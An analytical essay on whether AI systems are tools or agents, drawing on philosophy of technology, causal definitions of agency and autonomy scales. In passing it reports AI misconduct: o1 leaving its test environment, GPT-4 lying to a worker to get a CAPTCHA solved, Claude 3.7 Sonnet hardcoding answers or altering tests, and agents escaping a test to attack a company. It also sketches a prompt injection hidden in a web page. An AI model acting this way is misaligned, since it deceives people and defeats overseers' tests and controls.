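# Is AI Just a Tool? Why the Risk of AI Agents Depends on What They Can Do

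## What is being argued about tools and agents

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool, meaning something that people use for their own purposes and that does nothing towards those purposes on its own. If that is right, the danger of AI depends on who uses it and for what, as with a hammer. Critics dispute this description because companies now sell AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human involvement. They argue that the risk of an agent also depends on what it can do. The disagreement affects policy because a government that wants to limit harm from AI has to decide whether to examine how people use it, the systems themselves, or both.

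### The screwdriver, the knife and the adversary

One version of the criticism, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares AI with a screwdriver. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies should not build AI more capable than people. On a page of the book's online supplement, *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, they write that a screwdriver able to plan and carry out its own escape from the toolbox should perhaps no longer count as "just a tool". They support the comparison with two cases involving OpenAI models. The model o1 got out of its test environment to repair broken tests. An earlier model, GPT-4, got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors, and told the worker that it was not a robot but had a vision impairment.

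Both cases come from tests that people had set up, and in the CAPTCHA case someone had prompted the model to reason out loud. They are weak evidence that an AI system will set itself a purpose, but better evidence for the narrower claim that a model given a task can come up with a means that nobody picked for it. A further case on the same page is stronger evidence for this claim because it also arose in ordinary work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into the code or by altering the tests. Neither Anthropic nor users had asked for this behaviour. Anthropic reported it itself, and users complained about it.

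The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a broader claim in a Davos talk, saying that AI is "not just another tool. It is an agent" (transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). A person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or murder someone, he said, whereas AI is a knife that can make that decision itself. Harari had said much the same on The Daily Show, and Margaryan (2025) replied in *AI is not an agent* that machines lack the forethought and intention that agency requires. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a bookseller, Harari contrasted AI, which can write a new commentary on the Bible, with Gutenberg's printing press, which could only copy it.

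Comparing AI to a printing press supports a different conclusion from comparing it to a knife. A chatbot can draft a commentary, which no press could do, but a person still asks for the draft and decides what happens to it. Only the knife comparison is relevant to whether danger depends on the user, and it fits some AI systems much better than others.

Connor Leahy goes further than either. The Modern CTO podcast episode *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* introduces Leahy as US director of ControlAI, an organisation that warns about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. According to *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), a newsletter summary of a video, Leahy calls superintelligence "an adversary", rather than a weapon or a tool, that would destroy whichever nation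 built it. Leahy argues this partly because engineers do not write a modern model line by line and cannot tell how it works by reading it, and because training by reward favours whatever earns the reward, including deceit. Leahy also cites the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

"Adversary" is a much stronger word than "agent", because an adversary works against people, while an agent may pursue exactly the goal its user gave it. Leahy's claim also concerns a system that nobody has built yet. Someone can therefore reject his claim, or have no opinion on it, and still think Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the screwdriver.

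### How a model becomes an agent

The systems in dispute start from a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. Large language models, which produce text and computer code, are the best-known kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, explains that developers run an enormous number of examples through a network of simple processing units. An automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. Further training then rewards outputs that people prefer, or that prove correct. The model learns from the data how to do tasks such as summarising a contract or finding a bug, without anyone writing rules for them.

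A model by itself takes an input and returns an output. To make a product, a company adds other software to it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. To make an agent, developers add scaffolding, which is software that connects the model to other programs and runs it in a loop.

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to find out why a payroll program miscounts overtime and fix it. The scaffolding sends the model this request and a list of programs it may call, such as a file reader, a command line and a web browser. The model returns text. If the text contains a call to one of those programs, the scaffolding runs the program and adds the result, such as a file's contents or an error message, to the record. It then sends the whole record back to the model, which returns its next call. The loop continues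 until the model returns a final answer or the scaffolding reaches a limit on time or cost. More elaborate versions store notes for later or let the model pass parts of the job to copies of itself.

The accountant chose the goal, and whoever set up the agent chose the list of software. The model, not a person, chose to open the fourth file rather than the third, and to rewrite a function instead of correcting one number in it. Each of these choices affected what the model received next.

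The accountant could have used the same model as a tool by pasting the code into a chatbot, reading the suggested correction and trying it out. In January 2025, the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) stated that people mainly used general-purpose AI as a tool, and gave the example of a chatbot that writes code which a human then runs, debugs and fits into a larger project. The previous edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), made the same assessment. Most experts agreed at the time that AI could not carry out a programming or research project of several days on its own.

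That limit did not last. An autumn 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) described systems that operated autonomously for longer periods. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They still considered projects of several days out of reach. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work both alone and in large teams.

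The January 2025 description is still accurate for the many people who ask a chatbot a question and read the answer. But it always described how people used the models, and it stopped fitting part of the field once developers could put models in a loop and leave them running.

### The argument in five steps

The case against judging AI only by how people use it does not depend on Harari's claim about AI in general or Leahy's claim about superintelligence.

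1. A tool's danger depends on the person who uses it.
2. Some AI systems choose and carry out steps that no person chose.
3. The harm such a system can do depends on what it is able and allowed to do, whatever its users intend.
4. Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.
5. So people must judge risk from what the system can do, as well as from who uses it and for what.

The conclusion in step 5 is the capability view. According to the rival tool view, AI's danger comes from how people build, deploy and use it, so people should judge risk by use.

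Both sides can accept step 1, at least as a rule of thumb. It explains why judging by use works so well for ordinary objects. If every move towards a harm requires a person's decision, knowing the person and their purpose provides most of the information anyone needs.

Step 2 is that agents break this pattern by design. Bengio said in January 2025 that the main purpose of an agent is to reduce the need for human involvement and oversight, which makes the work faster and cheaper. In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote as evidence that companies want more than a tool. If a company built an agent that stopped for approval before every action, Step 1 would apply to it, but the customer would lose most of what they had paid for.

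Step 3 is easiest to see when the user is innocent. Attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions where it will come across them, such as on a web page. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotel prices, and one of the pages it reads might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's email to a stranger. The user's purpose is harmless and gives no clue to the possible damage, which depends on whether the agent can carry out the instruction and whether it has access to the email account. This is the reason for the words "able and allowed". A highly capable agent with no accounts and no network connection may be able to do less harm than a mediocre one with someone's bank password. Step 3 also sets only an upper limit on the damage. An agent that could forward the email may nearly always ignore the instruction, and how often it does so needs separate evidence.

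Step 4 would hold even if every AI system were a chatbot rather than an agent. Users can type anything into a general-purpose model, so no laboratory can test it in every situation in which people will use it. The thousands of languages people speak are enough to make that impossible. Companies can also move a model's abilities from one application to another, which is a problem for rules aimed at a single application. Nobody can list all the uses of paper or electricity either, so step 4 achieves little by itself. The unlisted uses of AI matter because some could do grave harm, and which harms are possible depends on the model's abilities. Bengio called what AI can do "a key contributor to many of the risks it poses".

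Companies already reason as step 5 recommends. In 2025 several of them released new models with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, they could not rule out through pre-release testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The public had not yet used those models, so the companies had no record of use to judge them by. OpenAI made a similar judgement in August 2026, when it announced that one of its models might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, a possibility it had previously ruled out. "Critical" is the highest level in the company's own framework for grading its models, as Bilge (2026) explains in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* on ControlAI's blog. The rating concerns what a model can do, so OpenAI could decide it without knowing who the users would be.

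Step 5 includes the words "as well as" because anyone who accepts all five steps still has to look at how a model is used. A false statement from the same model may seriously harm a patient but do a novelist no harm, so a test of the model alone cannot show how dangerous it is in a given setting. The January 2025 edition of the safety report states that an assessment of capability is not a full assessment of risk.

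### The tool view

Defenders of the tool view can accept that AI is dangerous and that agents are real. Their position is about where the danger comes from and who can do something about it. Every run of an agent depends on people who trained the model, people who connected it to files and accounts, and a person who gave it a goal. Any of them could have acted differently, and a court or regulator can hold all of them responsible, which it cannot do with a model. Margaryan defends a "human-at-the-helm" thesis, that AI should stay firmly under human control and serve purposes that people set. In Margaryan's view, calling machines agents takes agency away from individuals and gives it to machines, or more accurately to the people who design and control them. Margaryan also worries that people will come to depend on AI and lose some of their autonomy, but this is a danger in how people live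 with a tool. Even the chair of the safety reports, whose evidence the capability view relies on, insisted in January 2025 that "choices made by people" determine the future of AI. A defender can therefore accept step 2 as a description of how the software runs, including that no person picked the fourth file, and still argue that the decision to examine is the one a person made to run the agent on the payroll program.

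## What makes something a tool

The first step of the argument is that a tool's danger depends on who uses it. This claim is worth checking on things that contain no AI, because exceptions to it may predate AI.

### User, tool and target

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of a tool. Researchers who study animal behaviour have tried especially hard to define one, because they have to decide whether a dolphin that protects its nose with a sponge is using a tool. In *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, Dani and Ramsey (2025) find that the early definitions share a three-part structure in which a user employs a tool to affect a target. A carpenter driving a screw with a screwdriver fits this structure, but a climber gripping a ledge does not, because the climber isn't using the ledge to alter anything else.

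The definition most researchers now refer to, by Robert Shumaker and colleagues, adds that the user must hold and directly manipulate the tool and be responsible for orienting it properly. Under this definition, hunting with a spear or a bow counts as tool use, but hunting with a rifle does not, because the hunter never handles the bullet and does not control every link between the trigger and the animal. Dani and Ramsey object that this groups rifle hunting with nest building, when it is much closer to spear hunting. They are right about how people use the word, but Shumaker was also right that the hunter does not control everything that happens after the shot.

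Jon Dron's *Just a metatool?* offers a looser definition that also covers software and ideas. Dron, who studies learning and technology at Athabasca University, defines a tool as anything that an intelligent agent acts with "in order to do something to something else". When someone writes, the pen is a tool and the paper is not, but the paper becomes one if they scoop up dirt with it. Whether an object is a tool therefore depends on what a person is doing with it. In *How Education Works*, Dron notes that a screwdriver's designer cannot know all its uses in advance, since an owner may open a paint tin or commit a murder with it. The owner supplies both the purpose and the movements, so the screwdriver is a good example for the tool view.

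Dron contrasts a dish sponge, which is a tool, with a dishwasher, which is an appliance. Someone has to load the dishwasher, but its maker has already organised the washing. A vacuum cleaner is a mixture of the two because the motor sucks up dirt by itself while a person steers the hose. Dron groups generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) with the dishwasher, except that nobody designed the particular work it does. The user's actual tools are the prompts, and the AI is what Dron calls a "metatool", something that uses tools to do what a person asks.

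Dron's short definition of tool use, doing something with one thing in order to do something to another, does not by itself exclude AI agents. It covers an accountant who sends an agent to repair a payroll program, and also anyone who switches on a dishwasher. Dron's further condition about who organises the work excludes both. Downes, a writer on education, raises a related difficulty by asking whether pen and paper, taken together as a system, might be a tool. If they are, a defender of the tool view can call the whole AI system the tool.

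Another philosophical essay, *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), starts from the same difficulty but recommends the opposite label. It concedes that current AI fits neither word well, because it is "not agent enough to be an agent" and not enough like a tool to be one. It argues that treating AI programs as mere tools is still more accurate and practical, because calling them agents creates theoretical problems for little gain.

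Whether something counts as a tool doesn't settle how dangerous it is. By Dron's definition a gun is a tool and a dishwasher is not, but the gun is more dangerous. The word still matters because people draw conclusions from it. In *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, Sebastiaan Crul (2023) describes the usual picture of a tool as a passive thing that an active human wields. He traces it to Aristotle, who held that natural things have their own principle of movement while artifacts get their form and purpose from a maker. Anyone who pictures AI this way will naturally hold the user responsible when something goes wrong. Dron's question about who organised the work is more useful for judging danger, because it can have different answers for different parts of the same job.

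### Whether technology is neutral

The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" expresses a general thesis, that technology is morally neutral and only its uses are good or bad. Many people treat this as obvious. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, cites the mathematician Hannah Fry, who remarked that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Few philosophers have argued for the thesis at length. Joseph Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”*, is the main exception, and his argument has two premises:

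1. An artifact embodies a value, in any sense worth discussing, only if people can identify that value by examining the artifact.
2. People cannot identify values by examining artifacts.

Pitt concludes that artifacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense. He takes a value to be a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act.

The best-known case on the other side is the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" Winner made two claims. The first is that a design can build in a social effect. His example is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to block buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Winner's second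 claim is that some technologies need a particular social arrangement to work. He argued that a state that owns an atom bomb has to keep it under a strict chain of command, whatever the state's politics are otherwise.

Pitt responds to the bridge example by imagining that someone is asked to point to the value in an overpass's blueprint. They might point to the height, but the blueprint contains many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing identifies any of them as Moses's prejudice. They couldn't find the value in the finished bridge either, since it consists of bricks, stones and pavement. Pitt also asks whose values an artifact would hold, since a university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and a professional career to its players. He concludes that the values belong to the people.

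Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, argues against both premises. Against the first, Miller objects that whether a value is present doesn't depend on whether anyone can detect it. City benches with high bars between the seats stop homeless people from sleeping on them, and they work partly because most passers-by never notice what the bars are for. Against the second, Miller proposes a test under which an artifact embodies a value if its function reflects that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

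Heyndels finds neither of Miller's objections convincing but rejects Pitt's second premise for a different reason. Pitt describes a bridge as a heap of materials, and at that level of description we can find neither a value nor a bridge. When we call something a bridge, we already refer to what people made it to do. Researchers can discover functions by observation, as biologists do with living things, and once they know that the bars on a bench are there to keep people from lying down, the value is no longer mysterious. Heyndels also points out that Pitt's thesis is very strong. It says that artifacts *cannot* embody values, so one possible counterexample would refute it. Whether Winner's story about Moses is accurate, which historians have challenged, therefore matters little to the philosophical dispute.

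Heyndels's case is stronger, but the dispute settles less about danger than either side might hope. Pitt's thesis is about where values are, while the first step of the argument about AI is about what makes harm more or less likely, so someone can accept the thesis and still doubt that step. Even if Moses had no prejudice and the overpasses were low only to save money, a twelve-foot bus would still not fit under a nine-foot arch, and people without cars would still have had more trouble reaching the beach. Winner recognized that harm doesn't require intent. He also discussed a mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, that suited only large farms. The number of growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and Winner did not think that anyone had plotted this.

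### Six cases without AI

A more direct test of the claim that "danger depends on the user" is to ask, for particular harms, who chose the harmful event, when they chose it, and whether the maker could have foreseen it.

| Harm | Who chose it | When | Could the maker have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stabs a person with a screwdriver | The user | At that moment | Only as a remote possibility |
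| Someone shoots a person with a gun | The user | At that moment | Yes |
| A landmine kills a farmer | Nobody chose this death; a soldier chose to lay the mine | Perhaps years before | Yes |
| A thermostat lets the pipes freeze | Nobody | The householder set it days before | Yes, as a known kind of fault |
| An autopilot descends too steeply | Nobody; the pilots entered a number | About a minute before the crash | Probably |
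| The Morris worm crashes computers | Nobody chose the crashes; its author chose to release it | Hours before | Yes in kind, but not in scale |

A person chooses the harm whether they use a screwdriver or a gun, yet almost everyone regards the gun as more dangerous. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* compares guns with pillows. People have smothered relatives with pillows, but a gun is far more biased towards killing. So even where a person makes every decision, the danger depends on both what the person wants and how much harm the object lets them do. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further and argues that a gun changes its holder by making that person a potential gunman. The evidence for this is mixed, though the comparison with pillows does not depend on how carrying a gun feels. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat role and felt as if he were carrying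 a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it had been like becoming a superhero, and that sooner or later he would have pulled the trigger.

The soldier who lays a landmine decides where it goes, but the person who steps on it sets it off, possibly long after the war has ended and regardless of what the soldier intended. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty reflects this. It prohibits anti-personnel mines that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and it does so for every state that joins, however responsible its army. It does not cover mines that go off only when a soldier fires them by remote control. The treaty therefore distinguishes mines by whether their operator chooses when they explode.

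A thermostat is much less dangerous, though it too acts when nobody is there. It compares the temperature at its sensor with the temperature someone has set, and switches the heating on or off. Suppose a householder goes away for a week in January and the sensor is in a sunny room. The heating stays off, and a pipe on the north side of the house freezes and bursts. Even so, the thermostat is not very dangerous, because it can do only two things and in a house it controls only a boiler. The same device would be a serious hazard if it controlled a chemical reactor.

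An autopilot can produce a result that nobody chose, even when a trained user is present and paying attention. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. But the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the "33" they had entered meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, several times steeper than they wanted. Airbus later changed the display to make the two settings easier to tell apart, which suggests that much of the danger came from the design.

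Of the six, the Morris worm is the closest to an AI agent. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another on its own. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released this one from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 2 November 1988. According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), within 24 hours it hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected to the internet. Morris had wanted it to spread slowly and secretly.

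The Second Circuit's appeal judgment in his case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), explains what went wrong. Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he had the worm ask each computer whether it already had a copy, and copy itself only if the answer was no. But a programmer could have protected a computer by making it always answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. In the court's words, he "underestimated the number of times a computer would be asked the question". A computer that received 70 such queries would end up with about ten surplus copies, and each of those would send out its own queries, so the copying accelerated. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the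 message arrived too late.

Morris is responsible for the worm, and the court upheld his conviction without requiring proof that he meant to do damage. But his intentions were a poor guide to how dangerous the worm was. An observer who knew on the evening of 2 November only that a student wanted to spread a program quietly would have expected a nuisance, but could have predicted the crashes by reading the code and working out how fast the copies would multiply.

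### What is left of the first step

These six things depend on their users to different degrees. The screwdriver depends almost completely on its user, since it does nothing unless someone is moving it. The autopilot depends less on its pilots, who can still take over if they notice in time. The landmine and the worm depend even less on their users, because they keep working after the person who deployed them has left or lost control. The first step should therefore be qualified to say that a thing's danger depends on its user to the extent that each harmful event needs the user's decision. Even for hand-held objects, the danger also depends on what the object can do.

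Critics of the tool view cannot say that AI is the first technology to act without a person's decision at the time. Harari describes AI as a knife that decides for itself whom to cut, but the landmine is a crude earlier example, since it goes off without anyone holding it. Critics also need to do more than show that "tool" is a bad description of AI. Michael argues in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* that AI is an environment that people live in, but adds that the same could be said of electronic and digital media in general.

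The simple version of the tool view, in which only the user matters, fails. The broader version, in which people matter, fits all six cases, because people designed the autopilot's display, laid the mine and wrote the worm. But these people include makers and installers as well as users, and an inspector has to examine the thing the makers built to find out what they did. Defenders of the tool view can accept this, as they already do for aircraft.

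AI would raise a new problem only if it differed from the autopilot and the worm as well as from the screwdriver. For each of the older automatic devices, a person wrote down in advance what it would do and when, such as explode under a certain weight, heat below a certain temperature, or copy itself every seventh time a computer answered that it was already infected. Morris knew his worm's rule, though he misjudged how often it would apply. He also worked out the worm's four ways of breaking into a computer, and once administrators had blocked those, it could not look for a fifth. An AI agent would differ in a way that matters if, when someone blocked one route to its goal, it could find another that its makers had never written down.

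Animals can do this to some extent. A sheepdog works out its own way round a flock, and Dron compares generative AI with sheepdogs because nobody designed the details of what either does. A sheepdog does not normally use tools, but generative AI can use programming languages, software libraries and programs that search the web.

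## What makes an AI system an agent

Step 2 of the argument is that some AI systems choose and carry out actions that no person chose. Whether this is true depends on what counts as choosing, which researchers have not settled. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent systems, offers no definition of "AI agent" and states that none is widely accepted.

The field's best-known textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines "agent" broadly, as anything we can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them. This includes a thermostat. The book also has a stricter notion of autonomy, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, uses to distinguish the newer systems. A system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on what its designer already knew rather than on what it observes and learns. The Morris worm had little autonomy in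 this sense, because Morris had supplied all four of the methods it used to get into computers.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency by asking which kind of explanation is useful. As *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) summarises the idea, people can explain the same system's behaviour by its mechanism, which is the physical stance, or by beliefs and goals, which is the intentional stance. People tend to find the physical stance more helpful for planets and the intentional stance more helpful for animals. On this account, an agent is any system whose behaviour we can usefully understand as an attempt to achieve some objective.

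A chess engine easily qualifies as an agent, because a good player can often predict its next move by assuming that it is trying to win, while nobody could do so by measuring voltages in its chip. A coding agent qualifies for the same reason. A thermostat is a doubtful case, since we could say that it "wants" the room to be at 19 degrees, but a description of its switch is just as short and predicts its behavior just as well.

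This account's weakness is that it makes agency depend on what observers find useful. Orseau and colleagues tried to make it exact by comparing two descriptions of a system's behaviour, one as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs and one in terms of an objective. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this comparison is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so the method could mistake it for an agent.

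### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if someone widened the pipe.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can run left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse runs right, its chance of getting the cheese is

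(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

and if it runs left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose that experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start running left. It will also switch sides if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

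In a further experiment, the experimenters hand out cheese wherever the mouse ends up. Changes to the ice should then stop affecting which way it runs, which would show that the mouse cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The same procedure works on a thermostat that switches a heater on below 19 degrees:

1. The policy is "on below 19, off otherwise".
2. An electrician changes what the action does, by replacing the heater with a cooler on the same wires.
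3. The room drops to 18 degrees, the thermostat switches the cooler on, and the room gets colder. The thermostat leaves it on. The policy has not changed, although it now defeats its purpose, so the thermostat is not an agent.
4. If we include the designers in the system, the result is different. Had they known about the cooler, they would have built the switch the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent.

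Now take the coding agent that an accountant has asked to fix a payroll program:

1. The policy is the way it gets from the record of the job so far to its next action. Ordinarily it would edit the file that calculates overtime and then run the program to check the total.
2. Suppose that the company's software rebuilds this file from a template whenever the program runs, so that any edit to the file disappears.
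3. The agent edits the file, runs the program and gets the old, wrong total. A capable agent then rereads the file, finds its edit missing, searches for whatever overwrote it, and edits the template. Nobody had told it that a template existed.
4. To check that the correct total is the goal, suppose that the template had no effect on overtime. An agent pursuing the total would stop editing the template once it found this out.

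The coding agent passes, and the Morris worm would have failed at the third step.

Kenton and colleagues themselves raise a complication, which is that the connection strengths inside a model usually stay fixed once training ends. They concluded that a policy learnt in training is generally not an agent, because it can no longer adapt, and that the agent is the training process. Someone could likewise argue that the model in the payroll case was not an agent, because it applied one fixed rule throughout and only the record it received had changed.

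Later work takes a broader view of what counts as adaptation. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) treats adaptation as a matter of degree and notes that a prompt can teach a language model new things. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds its own definition on the causal test. It excludes the thermostat but accepts that a language model can adapt through its context while its parameters stay the same. This seems the better reading for judging risk, because a person who blocks an agent's route needs to know whether it will find another, and it makes little difference to them whether its parameters changed.

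Still, the result depends on what we decide to call the policy. In the comments under zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a post summarising the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on a prior division of the variables, but thought that repeating the same situation many times would supply a natural one. He also suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that adapt by themselves, unlike a thermostat, which only inherits its agency from its designers. A coding agent that finds the template without any retraining at least partly fits that description.

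### Agency in degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. They name four features and hold that a system has more agency the more it has of them, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal that people give it without their specifying how.
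- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

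A literature review illustrates the difference between a tool and a more agentic system. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, so the researcher no longer chooses which papers are relevant and may not be able to make that choice.

Underspecification comes closest to step 2, since it leaves the choice of steps to the system. This matters because of directness of impact, which means the steps take effect before anyone has looked at them. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, in the sense of running for long periods without an operator. Many factory robots run this way, but they repeat the same movements and affect only the product. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes a similar distinction between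 pursuing an objective by changing one's surroundings and being free to act without full supervision.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science, draws four properties from them, and gives each property a scale from 0 to 5.

| Scale | Level 0 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: acting without outside direction or control | Acts only as a person dictates | Does most tasks alone, but needs a person's input for critical decisions | Does every task without oversight |
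| Efficacy: perceiving and affecting the surroundings | Only observes | For example, has a minor impact on the physical world | Has nearly full control of a physical environment |
| Goal complexity | Has no goal | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones |
| Generality | Can do no task | Works in several fields that need different mental abilities | Can do every human cognitive task |

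A system's efficacy depends on how much it can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. The same degree of control gives a system the least efficacy in a simulation, more where people must act on its output, and the most in the physical world.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler scale, based on how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that programmers have written. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. People have less control at each successive level. With a multi-step agent, people still decide which functions exist, but the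 system decides which of them to use, when and how.

### Four systems on the scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and a chess engine should get the same ratings. They also rated ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot. Their rating of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to other software (3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity, 3 for generality) is a starting point for rating a coding agent, though today's agents work for much longer without help. They did not rate a route planner, but their descriptions of the levels fit one fairly well.

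| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 3–4 | 2–4 | 4 | 3 |

A route planner chooses steps that no person chose. Its programmers wrote a search procedure, but neither they nor the driver picked each turn. The driver still has to make the turns, though, and can see if a road is flooded. Step 2 requires a system to both choose steps and carry them out, and the route planner only chooses them.

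The chess engine AlphaZero does both. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes how it learnt chess by playing against itself, came up with entirely new moves, and improved as its developers removed human input. Step 2 is therefore clearly true of AlphaZero, yet it is harmless because it can only move pieces on a board. The argument needs step 3 because a system that chooses its own steps is dangerous only if those steps can affect something people care about.

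A plain chatbot can talk about almost anything, but it relies on the person reading to act on what it says. That person can reject bad advice, but this isn't always much protection, since people sometimes follow it.

The coding agent is hardest to place on the efficacy scale. In a sealed test environment, it rates about 2. On a company's live payroll system, it can change what employees receive without anyone else acting, yet it never touches a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into three kinds: simulated, affected through people, and physical. A live database fits none of these well. They do recognise that a single model's profile may vary hugely with its surroundings and the software attached to it.

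"Fully autonomous" also has more than one meaning. The coding agent is on the top rung of Mitchell and colleagues' ladder because it writes and runs code. But elsewhere in the same paper, they reserve the term for systems that can do this beyond predefined constraints, which a properly confined coding agent cannot do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it to mean working without any oversight or control. Legislators who banned "fully autonomous agents" would have to specify which meaning they intended.

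### Whether an agent needs a mind

None of these accounts requires a system to have a mind, and Margaryan thinks they therefore leave out what matters. Margaryan adopts a humanist account in which an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. These are nearly the same as the four parts of psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of human agency, in which people anticipate the results of their actions, commit to a course of action, hold their own conduct to a standard, and examine their own thoughts and motives. Margaryan thinks machines cannot currently do these things and concludes that AI is a tool.

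In support, Margaryan cites the philosophers Ober and Tasioulas (2024), who argue in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* that Aristotle's approach to ethics is the best framework for dealing with AI. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project*, they base the ethics of AI on human flourishing, especially on people exercising distinctively human capabilities. On this view, people should think of AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help individuals and communities to flourish, not as beings with moral standing comparable to ours.

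This is a view about how people should treat and build AI, and it could be correct even if AI systems act on their own. In an abstract on the Institute for Ethics in AI's page *Josiah Ober*, Ober recalls Aristotle's notorious doctrine that some people are slaves by nature, and that others should treat them as "animate tools" and direct their work. Enslaved people could plan, refuse and run away, and Aristotle didn't deny that they could act when he assigned them the monstrous status of tools. Similarly, someone who calls AI a tool in this sense is making a claim about whose purposes it should serve, which leaves open what it might do.

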